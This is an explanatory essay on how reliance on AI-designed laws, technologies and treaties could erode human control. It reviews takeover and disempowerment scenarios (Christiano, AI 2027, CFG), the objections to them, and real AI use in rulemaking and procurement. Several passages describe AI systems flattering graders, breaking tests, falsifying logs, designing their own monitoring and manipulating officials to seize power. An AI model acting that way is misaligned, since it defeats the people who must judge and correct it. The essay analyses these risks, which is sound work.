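# How reliance on AI-designed policies, technologies and treaties could erode human control

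## Scenarios in which helpful AI designs end human control

Governments and companies may increasingly adopt policies, technologies and agreements that AI systems design, because those designs work well. The danger is that people gradually lose control, meaning that they can no longer judge, change or undo the arrangements that govern them. Several authors have described how this could happen, but they disagree about how much has to go wrong inside the AI systems. In some scenarios, every system does roughly what its owner asked. In others, the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals other than those their developers or users intended, and they conceal it. The disagreement matters in practice because a reliable way of giving AI systems the intended goals would prevent only the scenarios that depend on misalignment.

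In every scenario, the outcome depends on whether people can evaluate and reverse AI designs. Evaluating a design means finding out whether it serves the people it affects, without relying on the designer's word. Reversing it means withdrawing or replacing it without more disruption or expense than society can bear. The scenarios differ in when and why people lose each ability. They are arguments in story form, and a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent without showing that it is likely.

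### Drift without a hostile machine

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the familiar picture of a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise. In the first half, disaster comes solely from pursuing what can be measured. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. That method cannot help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether Alice would help create the society he wants, and judging that takes understanding. Machine learning lets people search an enormous range of strategies for whatever scores best, so it widens the existing gap between goals that can be scored and goals that cannot.

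In this story, people adopt institutions that pursue proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. Companies pursue profit, police forces pursue fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security, and legislatures pass laws that their designers have optimised to look like solutions to real problems. For a while the arrangement looks good because much of it is good, and people do get richer. Then the proxies stop tracking what people want. Police keep the reported sense of security high by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors try to do something useful with their profits, and advisers manipulate them into believing they have.

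The legislative case comes closest to an AI-made design, meaning a policy, technology, institution or agreement whose substance an AI system mainly worked out. It is also worse than the other cases. A falsified crime figure misleads people about crime, but in Christiano's account, legislation eventually keeps looking successful by weakening people's ability to perceive problems at all, which they would need to judge the next law, and by supplying ever more convincing accounts of where the world is going.

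Christiano expects evaluation to fail gradually. At first, people notice the trouble, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. In time these repairs also become too hard for people to work out, so they hand them to systems that learn by trial and error and again aim at something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. This step is central to his account because people can tolerate not understanding much of what they are repairing as long as they understand the repair. Once AI designs the repair too, people can judge it no better than they could judge the original.

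Competition and confusion then prevent reversal, even if no AI system has hidden aims. Popular movements push for reform without a clear target. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since the forces involved look like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that cuts back sharply on AI falls behind its neighbours economically and militarily, and the whole system is optimising for apparent prosperity, among other things. Christiano thinks people may never reach a consensus that things have gone badly wrong.

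The main weakness of Christiano's scenario is that most of its transitions rely on the word "eventually". He describes which way the pressure pushes but doesn't estimate how fast human correction falls behind. If reformers can improve the proxies about as quickly as optimisers exploit them, the process stops partway, with expensive regulators but humans still in control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose influence step by step, without any proxy going wrong and with no sudden seizure of power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Even regimes that seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide relied on human beings. This dependence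 left people some influence and brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. The paper suggests that the dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. A person who buys coffee can put farmers, hauliers and baristas to work because she has money, and she has money mainly because someone needs her work. If AI does the work instead, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and production stops following what workers want. Citizens' political influence weakens in a similar way, because a government funded mostly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give them a say.

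In this scenario, firms and offices replace human work and decisions with AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason. AI systems are expected to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply. A firm can copy them for the price of computing power, and they carry few of the legal duties that come with employees. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that do not. Some of the pressure to adopt AI begins before the systems are good enough to do the work, because people stop learning tasks they expect to disappear.

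The usual economic measures do not show that people are losing control. In the milder scenario, which "Gradual Disempowerment" calls relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of economic decisions shrinks. GDP rises and technology advances, but neither trend shows who is making the decisions. In the harsher scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. People would certainly notice this, but too late to reverse it. The paper's central explanation is that people might use one social system to correct another, but all of these systems are shifting together. For example, citizens could use the state to protect wages, but firms that profit from automation are meanwhile using their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

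Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They establish something narrower than that, namely that institutions would lose one strong reason to serve people. Whether the institutions would then stop is a further question. Many states look after pensioners, who supply little labour. (Those same states depend on the labour of nearly everyone else, so the example does not settle much.)

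### Advisers with aims of their own

The second half of *What failure looks like* adds the risk of AI systems that seek influence. Machine learning tries out a vast number of decision-making patterns and keeps those that perform well. Some of these patterns may seek influence, and they would perform well because that is how a system gains influence. Christiano does not claim to know how common they would be. One reason to worry is that a great many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to behave well as a way of gaining influence. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

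Early on, influence-seeking AI systems gain ground by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and make reasonable-seeming policy recommendations so that more people consult them. Good advice is therefore weak evidence that a system is honest, because a patient influence-seeker would give the same advice as an honest system. Giving more power to whichever systems seem trustworthy can make matters worse, since seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain power. Catching small failures promptly can also backfire, because people may then never experience the medium-sized failure that would have alarmed them into acting.

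In this version, reversal becomes impossible once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start the collapse. Christiano also describes a quiet variant in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens, and when they try to respond, their response depends on the same automated systems.

In a later talk at an alignment workshop, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which such a threshold could lie. AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most trades, and they would fight any war. People in these fields use AI to tell them what is going on, and very few humans understand the domains that matter most. Today people usually have to learn a field before applying AI to it, but Christiano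 expects that learning to be automated too. When a listener objected, he agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer systems and more human labour went into deploying each one.

In such a world, the less people understand a decision, the more they train AI systems on the results of following the systems' recommendations. AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because events move too fast for human supervisors.

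Christiano does not regard any of this as bad in itself. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does. The change is that nobody would. His optimistic futures also include a stage at which AI systems, acting together, could take power, but in those futures people first wait until they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try. The talk thus distinguishes dependence, meaning reliance that continues after the workable alternative is gone, from catastrophe, while the rest of the literature tends to treat the two together. Dependence makes catastrophe possible, but for Christiano, whether it happens depends on the systems' aims.

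Christiano's main account of how the aims go wrong starts from those training results. A system that learns to maximise a measured outcome may learn to corrupt the measurement. It can flatter the human who scores it, or write code that breaks the tests people use to judge it. Later it can falsify logs, or tamper with a server so that investigators find nothing. When people catch and penalise such a trick, training may teach the system not to cheat, or to cheat only where nobody will find out. Christiano said that he did not know which lesson systems would learn, and that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably come in advance.

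The fullest narrative of a trusted but hostile adviser is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (April 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Its "race" ending branches off in October 2027, when OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but a joint committee of company and government votes 6–4 to keep using it. Staff then apply quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the cause, so evaluation has failed before the wider public adopts anything. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 designs much of the monitoring meant to catch it and ensures that the committee never sees the kind of evidence that would make the committee stop.

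In AI 2027, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly for advice by December 2027, and most people with access spend hours a day with it. They find it better than any human employee at explaining complicated issues and finding ways to reach their goals. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying extremely well, but AI 2027 does not assume it can talk anyone into anything, and maintains that the plot would hold if it had only the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. Its bias is therefore hard to catch, since it arguably plays down the case for actions that would go against its interests. AI 2027 describes that December, when GDP is soaring and politics is friendlier, as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

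In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case may be sound, but it concerns misuse by people, and the danger in this scenario comes from the system's own goals. Copies of Agent-5 in government then manage the transition out of work so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. Tax revenues soar, the politicians it advises are unusually generous to displaced workers, and new medicines arrive every week.

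In such a climate, people discount critics' new warnings because they remember earlier ones about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock-market crashes, none of which came true. By mid-2028 people are mocking the AI safety community, and some of its members admit that they were wrong. Forecasters who are repeatedly wrong do deserve less trust, but their record is a poor guide to how an AI system will behave later if it gains by waiting.

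The step that closes off reversal is industrial. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AI acts as central planner and officials waive the usual rules. Displaced workers pour in for the high salaries and take detailed instructions from Agent-5 through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, building factories whose designs are generations ahead of anything people had. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity. By the end of the year the zones turn out a million robots a month. Humans still sign off the high-level decisions, and they almost always accept what the AI recommends. To withdraw at this stage a government would have to disarm in front of its rival and shut down its fastest-growing industry. (The story goes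 on to a treaty that the two countries' AI systems propose.)

The plot depends on Agent-5 having hidden aims. If it had the goals its developers intended, the same events would describe a capable government that was reckless about safeguards. AI 2027 presents the scenario as one of many possible futures. Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. They also wrote an ending from the same branching point in which people slow down and stay in control. They have since revised their dates. A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later, and refers readers to newer forecasts. Later dates would not change the order of events, but a slower pace might, because the decision to carry on rests on a two-month lead.

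### One history with two endings

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), makes it unusually easy to isolate the question of hidden aims. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. The "Take-off" scenario assumes that AI systems take over their own development and that rivalry between the United States and China pushes safety work aside.

Evaluation weakens gradually, starting early in the scenario. In 2026 AI agents begin to tell researchers what they want to hear, and the AI systems that grade them reward the flattery. By late 2027 a small team at the fictional company FrontierAI is uneasy because its models seem too well behaved. They almost never depart from the guidelines, although older models often did. The company has built moderately accurate lie detectors, but these use older models as a baseline, and those models may also have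 told researchers what they wanted to hear. Executives dismiss the worry. In 2028 the company's flagship model, Pantheon, persuades researchers with arguments tailored to how each one thinks. A sceptical mathematician, for example, might receive a proof built around a favourite technique. When the American president asks for a public release, the chief executive resists until Pantheon convinces him to agree.

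Businesses that adopt Pantheon or its Chinese counterpart, Sage, rapidly outpace the rest. Terrorists then use an unguarded copy of a Sage model to create a virus and release it at an airport, and only a swift lockdown contains it. This public scare, which has no equivalent in *AI 2027*, sets off protests. Governments crack down on laboratories, monitor wastewater and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These measures address the virus but don't reduce society's reliance on AI, and intelligence agencies had used their own superintelligent systems to spot the plot. By 2030 AI runs entire organisations while human leaders approve its recommendations. People still overruled the systems a year earlier, but they stopped because the AI was nearly always right.

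The story divides here. In "The cognitive revolution", governments keep some control. The AI systems calm public debate and promote policies that prevent unrest, and the economy grows until people can no longer understand it. Many people are healthier and richer than before and partly withdraw from civic life. The systems consult humans regularly but no longer act solely in human interests. Some have acquired a drive to solve mathematical problems and occasionally claim resources that people want. In 2032, after a discussion guided by AI systems, humanity agrees to pause and decide what kind of future it wants.

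In "Loss of control", most of the advanced AI systems have been misaligned all along, in different ways. Early in 2032, drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within a day, and their replacements all push for more robots. The AI systems settle their differences by building a common successor. The successor spares some humans, who live in comfortable enclaves they are not allowed to leave.

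Both endings share every event up to early 2030. A citizen in that year could not tell which one lay ahead, and could do little about it even if she knew. The two endings are invented and prove nothing about real systems, but they make the consequences of failed evaluation concrete. The same habit of approving AI designs leads to abundance or captivity, depending on a fact that nobody can check. The happy ending is also less secure than it looks, because CFG describes governments that retain some control and, in the same passage, people who can no longer shape the future they face. The pause of 2032 could show that humans still steer, or just as well that the AI systems had no reason to prevent it.

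### Objections to the gradual story

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios like these leave out society. In his August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticizes Kulveit and his co-authors, along with a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until social systems collapse. He observes that both papers emphasize feedback but include only feedback that makes things worse, with nothing to counteract it. In both, he notes, the public is passive, the technology spreads evenly across the globe, and there is little serious conflict.

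He then lists the forces that could redirect such a path. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as depositors who think a sound bank is failing can make it fail. They also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Institutions in the European Union, China and the United States differ, so AI will spread through them at different speeds. People who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance. The expectation of transformative AI might even cause a social rupture before the technology arrives, which is the "social singularity" of his title.

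The objection that people would notice their loss of control and coordinate against it is largely persuasive. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent outcome, which requires the pressure to adopt AI to prevail everywhere. A country that held out and prospered would show the rest a working alternative. Kulveit and colleagues respond that attempts to defend human influence in one system meet pressure from the others, and that those who resist lose out to those who do not. Christiano's remark about states that brake applies the same argument to nations. Both responses assume that adopters gain a large and decisive advantage, but neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Christiano measure it.

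A stronger reply is that the AI systems in these stories produce designs that work, which removes much of the grievance that has driven resistance. Jedlička's historical cases are mostly revolts against harm, above all the loss of a livelihood, and he expects organised opposition if governments fail to respond with redistribution, protected roles or similar measures. In *AI 2027*, the AI-made policy consists of those measures. Some grievance would remain, because reactance needs only the sense of losing a freedom, and a comfortable person can have that. But Jedlička also expects many people to grow attached to AI systems and defend them.

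He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest breaks out, seemingly without warning. A revolt that came after the alternatives to AI had gone would do little to reassure anyone worried about whether reliance on it can be reversed. His critique seriously weakens the case for a smooth, worldwide loss of human control, but it does much less to rule out a loss that continues for decades in one country, or in one sector across many countries.

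In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales argues that AI systems gaining great power would not necessarily leave humans powerless. Much writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems could gain such power, then treats human powerlessness as the obvious result. Bales separates power over others from power to do things. If one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something. But one party can gain power to do things without others losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich while leaving everyone else more capable too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to do things, so the step from "AI gains power" to "humans lose it" confuses the two meanings of "power".

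Bales reconstructs the argument more carefully and finds that it needs strong premises. He distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which they have no influence over the course of civilisation. Large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes plausible mainly if some AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can never be fully met. A program that only has to decide within a minute whether to buy a particular share would gain nothing from controlling the world. AI systems may also have reason to control people only if they are capable enough to succeed but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human interference. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. Bales regards the existing arguments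 for the strong premises as speculative.

This objection applies to *AI 2027*, which gives Agent-5 the kind of unbounded goal that Bales says needs defending, and the plot depends on that goal. The scenario does address his point about force, because Agent-5 passes up an open coup while humans could still shut it down, and lobbies instead. Bales allows that economic pressure and social manipulation might disempower people without violence, but says that the case then becomes more complicated to make.

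His argument has little force against scenarios in which no machine is hostile. He mentions at the outset that the spread of AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and shape it. He calls this a form of disempowerment and leaves it for others to study. In his notes he grants that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, and adds that modelling their interactions would take a separate paper. *What failure looks like* discusses the complexity he sets aside in its first half.

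AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, sets out one such argument in a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two co-authors, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. According to the argument, AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand over most decisions where competence matters, and the systems can gain control of other decisions through manipulation. Humans will then lose control of the future, and the future will turn out badly by human standards. The only counterargument the page lists is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will.

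The counterargument that people stay in charge of superior software has decades of ordinary experience behind it. The best reply, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that earlier technologies either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI systems increasingly do both. A further reply is that the owner of ordinary software can usually tell whether it did the job, and can buy another product if it did not. These two abilities keep the owner in charge, however superior the software, so the counterargument is sound wherever owners have them. It offers no reassurance about cases where they have been lost.

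AI Impacts also quotes a comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that shows how human control might lapse. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to advise him. Interviews, work trials and references help him very little, because a capable fraud would pass them all. Humanity starts with its own experts and institutions and is handing work to AI gradually, so it is not yet as dependent as the comparison assumes. The scenarios are claims about how it might end up in the child's position.

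The last step in the AI Impacts argument is that losing control leads to a bad future, but in CFG's gentler ending it does not. Bales leaves open a similar case, in which humans flourish on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without asking them. Someone who cares only about how well people live may find that acceptable, but people would still be unable to correct the arrangement if it changed.

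### The scenarios side by side

The scenarios are more alike in how evaluation fails than in what the AI systems aim to do. The last column shows whether each scenario would still end human control if every AI system had the aims its developers intended.

| Scenario | What people adopt | Why it looks good | When evaluation fails | When reversal fails | Does it need hidden aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
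| *What failure looks like*, first half | Laws, policing and companies that steer by measurable targets | The targets improve and people get richer | When repairs to the targets also exceed human reasoning | When states that brake fall behind and the system works against reform | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI in place of human work and decisions | It is cheaper and faster, and the economy grows | While growth masks the shrinking human share of decisions | When firms and states no longer need people, and each weakens the checks on the other | No |
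| *What failure looks like*, second half, with Christiano's talk | Useful services, reasonable policy advice and AI that monitors AI | The advice works and people fix the small failures | When few humans understand the important domains | When society could not recover from many systems failing together | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, race ending up to 2028 | Advice to officials, managed job losses and special economic zones | Incomes and tax revenues soar, and predicted disasters do not come | October and November 2027, when quick fixes hide the warning signs and Agent-5 shapes its own monitoring | After December 2027, and more firmly once the zones grow | Yes |
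| CFG, "The cognitive revolution" | AI-run organisations and AI-guided policy | The AI is nearly always right, and people are healthier and richer | From late 2027, as progress outruns human comprehension | Around 2030 to 2031, though people still agree on a pause in 2032 | No |
| CFG, "Loss of control" | The same organisations and policies up to 2030 | The same successes up to 2030 | From late 2027, with most experts confident of alignment until 2032 | Before the attacks of 2032, once AI systems control critical infrastructure | Yes |

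## Where AI already designs policy and technology, and why its designs are adopted

Governments and companies already use AI to help design rules, purchasing procedures and computer systems. In most known cases a person still approves the result, but how much that person has delegated to the AI can vary widely. A lawyer who rewrites an AI's first draft has delegated much less than one who only corrects typos in a finished text before signing it, and the public can't tell the difference from the signature.

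The cases are easier to compare on a scale of four degrees. In the lowest, AI drafts the wording of a rule after a person has settled what the rule should do. In the second, AI recommends what to do, and nothing happens until a person acts. In the third, AI decides, and its choice takes effect unless a person vetoes it. In the highest, AI decides and nobody reviews the individual choice beforehand.

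The largest step on this scale is from recommending to deciding subject to a veto, because the system's choice then takes effect even if a busy official does nothing, whereas a recommendation would go no further. A system's legal place on the scale can also differ from its place in practice, as in *AI 2027*, where officials almost never use their right to refuse.

### Lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

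The United Arab Emirates has announced the broadest plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which will use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, executive procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, says the system would help write new laws, revise old ones and track how laws affect society. *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, from Middle East AI News, adds that the system would track these effects in real time, recommend reforms and speed up legislation by up to 70%.

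The plan therefore covers both drafting and recommending. Recommending matters more because lawmakers can reject a bad proposal they have read, but will struggle to notice a reform the system never suggested. The system would also measure the effects of laws it had recommended. If lawmakers relied on it for both recommendations and measurements, they would need their own statisticians and inspectors to evaluate its designs.

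People still enact the laws, which the president signs and promulgates under the federal constitution. BSA Law, a local law firm, treats human oversight as part of the scheme in its commentary *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025). In May 2025 the General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) introduced the system to more than 120 leaders from federal and local government. The 70% figure is a forecast from the launch, and testing it would require comparing laws made with and without the system.

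### Transport rules in the United States

The most detailed account of AI drafting binding rules concerns the US Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with Google Gemini, a large language model (an AI system that generates text). More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before, and one recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, whereas complex rules can currently take years.

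The plan formally involves the lowest degree of delegation, since staff choose the subject and correct the draft, and the department issues the rule. But one employee took the presenter to mean that staff would become proofreaders, and a model that does nine-tenths of the work will probably also make many substantive choices, such as which evidence to cite and which exceptions to allow.

The demonstration did not suggest that the technology was ready for this. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text that would actually enter the Code of Federal Regulations. (Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.)

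According to another employee, the presenter also called most of what goes into these documents' preambles "word salad". But an agency gives its reasons in the preamble, and federal law requires rules to rest on reasoned decision-making. An article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that an agency using a language model must therefore explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Approving the output of an error-prone tool without that explanation would be "arbitrary and capricious", which is a legal ground for courts to strike down a rule.

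That standard can be enforced only if someone knows that an agency used AI. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, notes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that AI-written text can go undetected, so a person with grounds to sue may never find out (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) reports that an advocacy group, the National Student Legal Defense Network, sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to try to obtain this information.

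The DOT plan had already produced a draft of one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. In May 2026 Skerry wrote that nobody yet knew whether a rule written with Gemini would survive in court. Other agencies seem to have begun with the smaller task of managing public comments on proposed rules. Several, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, are using or testing AI mainly for this purpose, according to a summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

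Some American tools go beyond drafting and help choose which rules to abolish. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, says another tool, SweetREX, could pick rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would decide how much human oversight or approval to require. The Center for Progressive Reform names the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as users. The center warns that private contractors develop many government AI systems under purchasing rules that often require far less transparency than rulemaking law does.

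A tool of this kind shows how small delegations can add up. An official might reasonably let AI sort the comments because there are so many, and separately let it draft the replies. If AI also chose and wrote the rule, it would still only have made recommendations at each step, but nobody in the agency would need to have thought through the whole question. By the definition used here, the rule would be an AI-made design even though a human signed it.

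### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania made the boldest claim of any government and has since retreated from it. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant, as the minister for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. According to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was originally meant to assess each bid independently. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption" and forecast that 95% of the procurement process would be AI-powered by 2026. Tirfax News reported that the system, a joint project with Microsoft, would remove human contact from nearly every stage. If taken at face value, these plans rank near the top of the scale.

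Diella was never legally a minister. As the *Crossed Wires* column in South Africa's Daily Maverick (2025) pointed out, Albania's constitution reserves the office for human beings. The columnist called the appointment a clever marketing ploy, but asked who would care about the title if Diella could do the job better than a human minister.

By 2026 the government described a different arrangement. In a speech that Albania's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said AI would help analyse risks and draft tender documents. Diella would oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. It would also fill in each company's details from more than 40 public registers, sparing firms much paperwork. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. Rama said the government was now ready to start building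 the system.

He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni. Contrary to the first plan, he said, the process would not stay "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand, as Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports. He expected losing bidders to want to inspect every page. They have both the motive and the knowledge to find mistakes, which makes the new plan considerably easier to evaluate than the old one. On the scale, the new plan counts as drafting and recommending.

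If Diella does go into full use and tenders become cleaner, the improvement would partly continue an earlier trend. According to Rama's own figures, the share of procurement procedures without competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest year, before the new system existed. The Albanian outlet 24 Orë, relaying the investigative network OCCRP, also reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. An investigation does not establish guilt, but Diella's judgments of bids can be trusted only as far as the people who can alter it.

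*AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) notes that Albania also uses AI to translate its legislation and align it with the *acquis*, the body of European Union law that candidate countries must adopt. This use has received much less publicity. Most of the substance comes from EU law, so reviewers can compare the result with an independent text.

### How an AI can work out a policy

A language model that drafts a regulation draws on the many regulations in its training data. In an older line of research, a system tries out policies, scores the results and gradually improves. This is a clearer example of an AI working out the substance of a policy.

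In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which AI agents of differing skill gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A separate AI planner set the income-tax rate for each bracket and shared the revenue equally among the agents. Through trial and error, the agents learned to earn income without too much effort, and the planner learned to raise the product of equality and productivity. The planner's task was hard because the agents changed their behaviour whenever it changed the tax. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax.

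The planner's schedule scored 16% higher on the combined score than the alternatives, including one based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simplified version with human participants, the AI schedule only matched Saez's on that score, but did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to low earners. Much of the advantage thus depended on simulated taxpayers. The researchers also chose the target themselves, and someone who cares more about equality than productivity would want a different tax.

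In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. Groups of four people played an online game in which each received money, often in unequal amounts, and could keep it or put it into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule then divided it among the players. The researchers first trained simulated players to contribute and vote as the human players had, then trained the AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule and voted for one of them.

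The AI's rule won majorities against the standard alternatives, which included giving everyone equal shares and returning to each player the proceeds of their own contribution. It rewarded players mainly for the fraction of their money they put in, so a poor player who gave nearly everything did better than a rich player who gave the same sum, and free riders got little back.

The players were unusually well placed to judge the rules because they tried both in a short session, saw what each paid them, and heard no campaign for either. Voters rarely have these advantages with a real tax law, whose effects take years to appear and are hard to separate from other changes. Training a system to win votes is also less reassuring if the system can talk to the voters. The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular rule when people can easily try it out, but it didn't test what happens when they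 can't.

A more recent project, *LLM Economist* by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), replaces the simple agents with language models. Up to 100 simulated workers receive personal profiles based on US census statistics and decide how much to work. Another model generates tax schedules, starting from the current federal brackets. In the simulation, these schedules produced higher overall welfare than Saez's formula. The workers are more varied than the simulated wood-gatherers of 2020, but their behavior reflects a language model's predictions of how people act, and real taxpayers may act differently. On the scale, all three projects would at most supply recommendations to a government.

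### Designs for data centres and software

AI-made designs are most established in computing, where a machine can often score a design within minutes. Google DeepMind announced the leading example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests run and score each version, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google said at the time that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. At Google's scale, even that small percentage would be worth a lot of money.

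The scheduling rule belongs at two places on the scale. AI drafted it and people approved it, but it now assigns each job without human review. Ordinary software also runs automatically, so this alone does not show that people have lost control. They lose it only if they can no longer judge or replace the rule. AlphaEvolve's solution is easier to judge and replace because it is a short piece of readable code. Google's engineers preferred it to a competing neural-network approach because it performed better and because they could interpret, debug and predict it. With later designs, engineers may have to choose between one that works well and one they can understand.

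AI also writes a good deal of ordinary software. As early as October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. The figure is self-reported, and because it counts lines of code, it doesn't show how much of the design was left to AI. A programmer may have decided exactly what the code should do and used AI only to draft it, or may have described a goal and accepted whatever worked.

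### Pressures to adopt, and reasons for delay

Officials mention speed more than any other benefit. Zerzan's 20-minute drafts and the Emirati promise of 70% faster lawmaking both assume that writing takes up most of the time. Skerry disputes this for the United States, arguing that agencies struggle mainly with corporate and political opposition to finishing rules. She also thinks that checking an AI-made record thoroughly would likely take longer than having experts compile it. Her employer, Public Citizen, campaigns against AI in rulemaking, and nobody seems to have tested her claim about checking. Zerzan's remarks suggest that an agency might avoid lengthy checks by accepting lower quality. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to ProPublica. A lower standard makes drafting with AI faster, and it also gives the agency less reason to act on objections about quality.

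AI's low cost is more attractive to an agency that is short of staff. The DOT has lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump's second term began, including more than 100 attorneys, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. An office that has lost its rule writers has more use for AI that drafts rules, but fewer people who can judge the drafts. The cuts came first, so AI did not cause the shortage, but the shortage can turn an optional tool into one the office needs.

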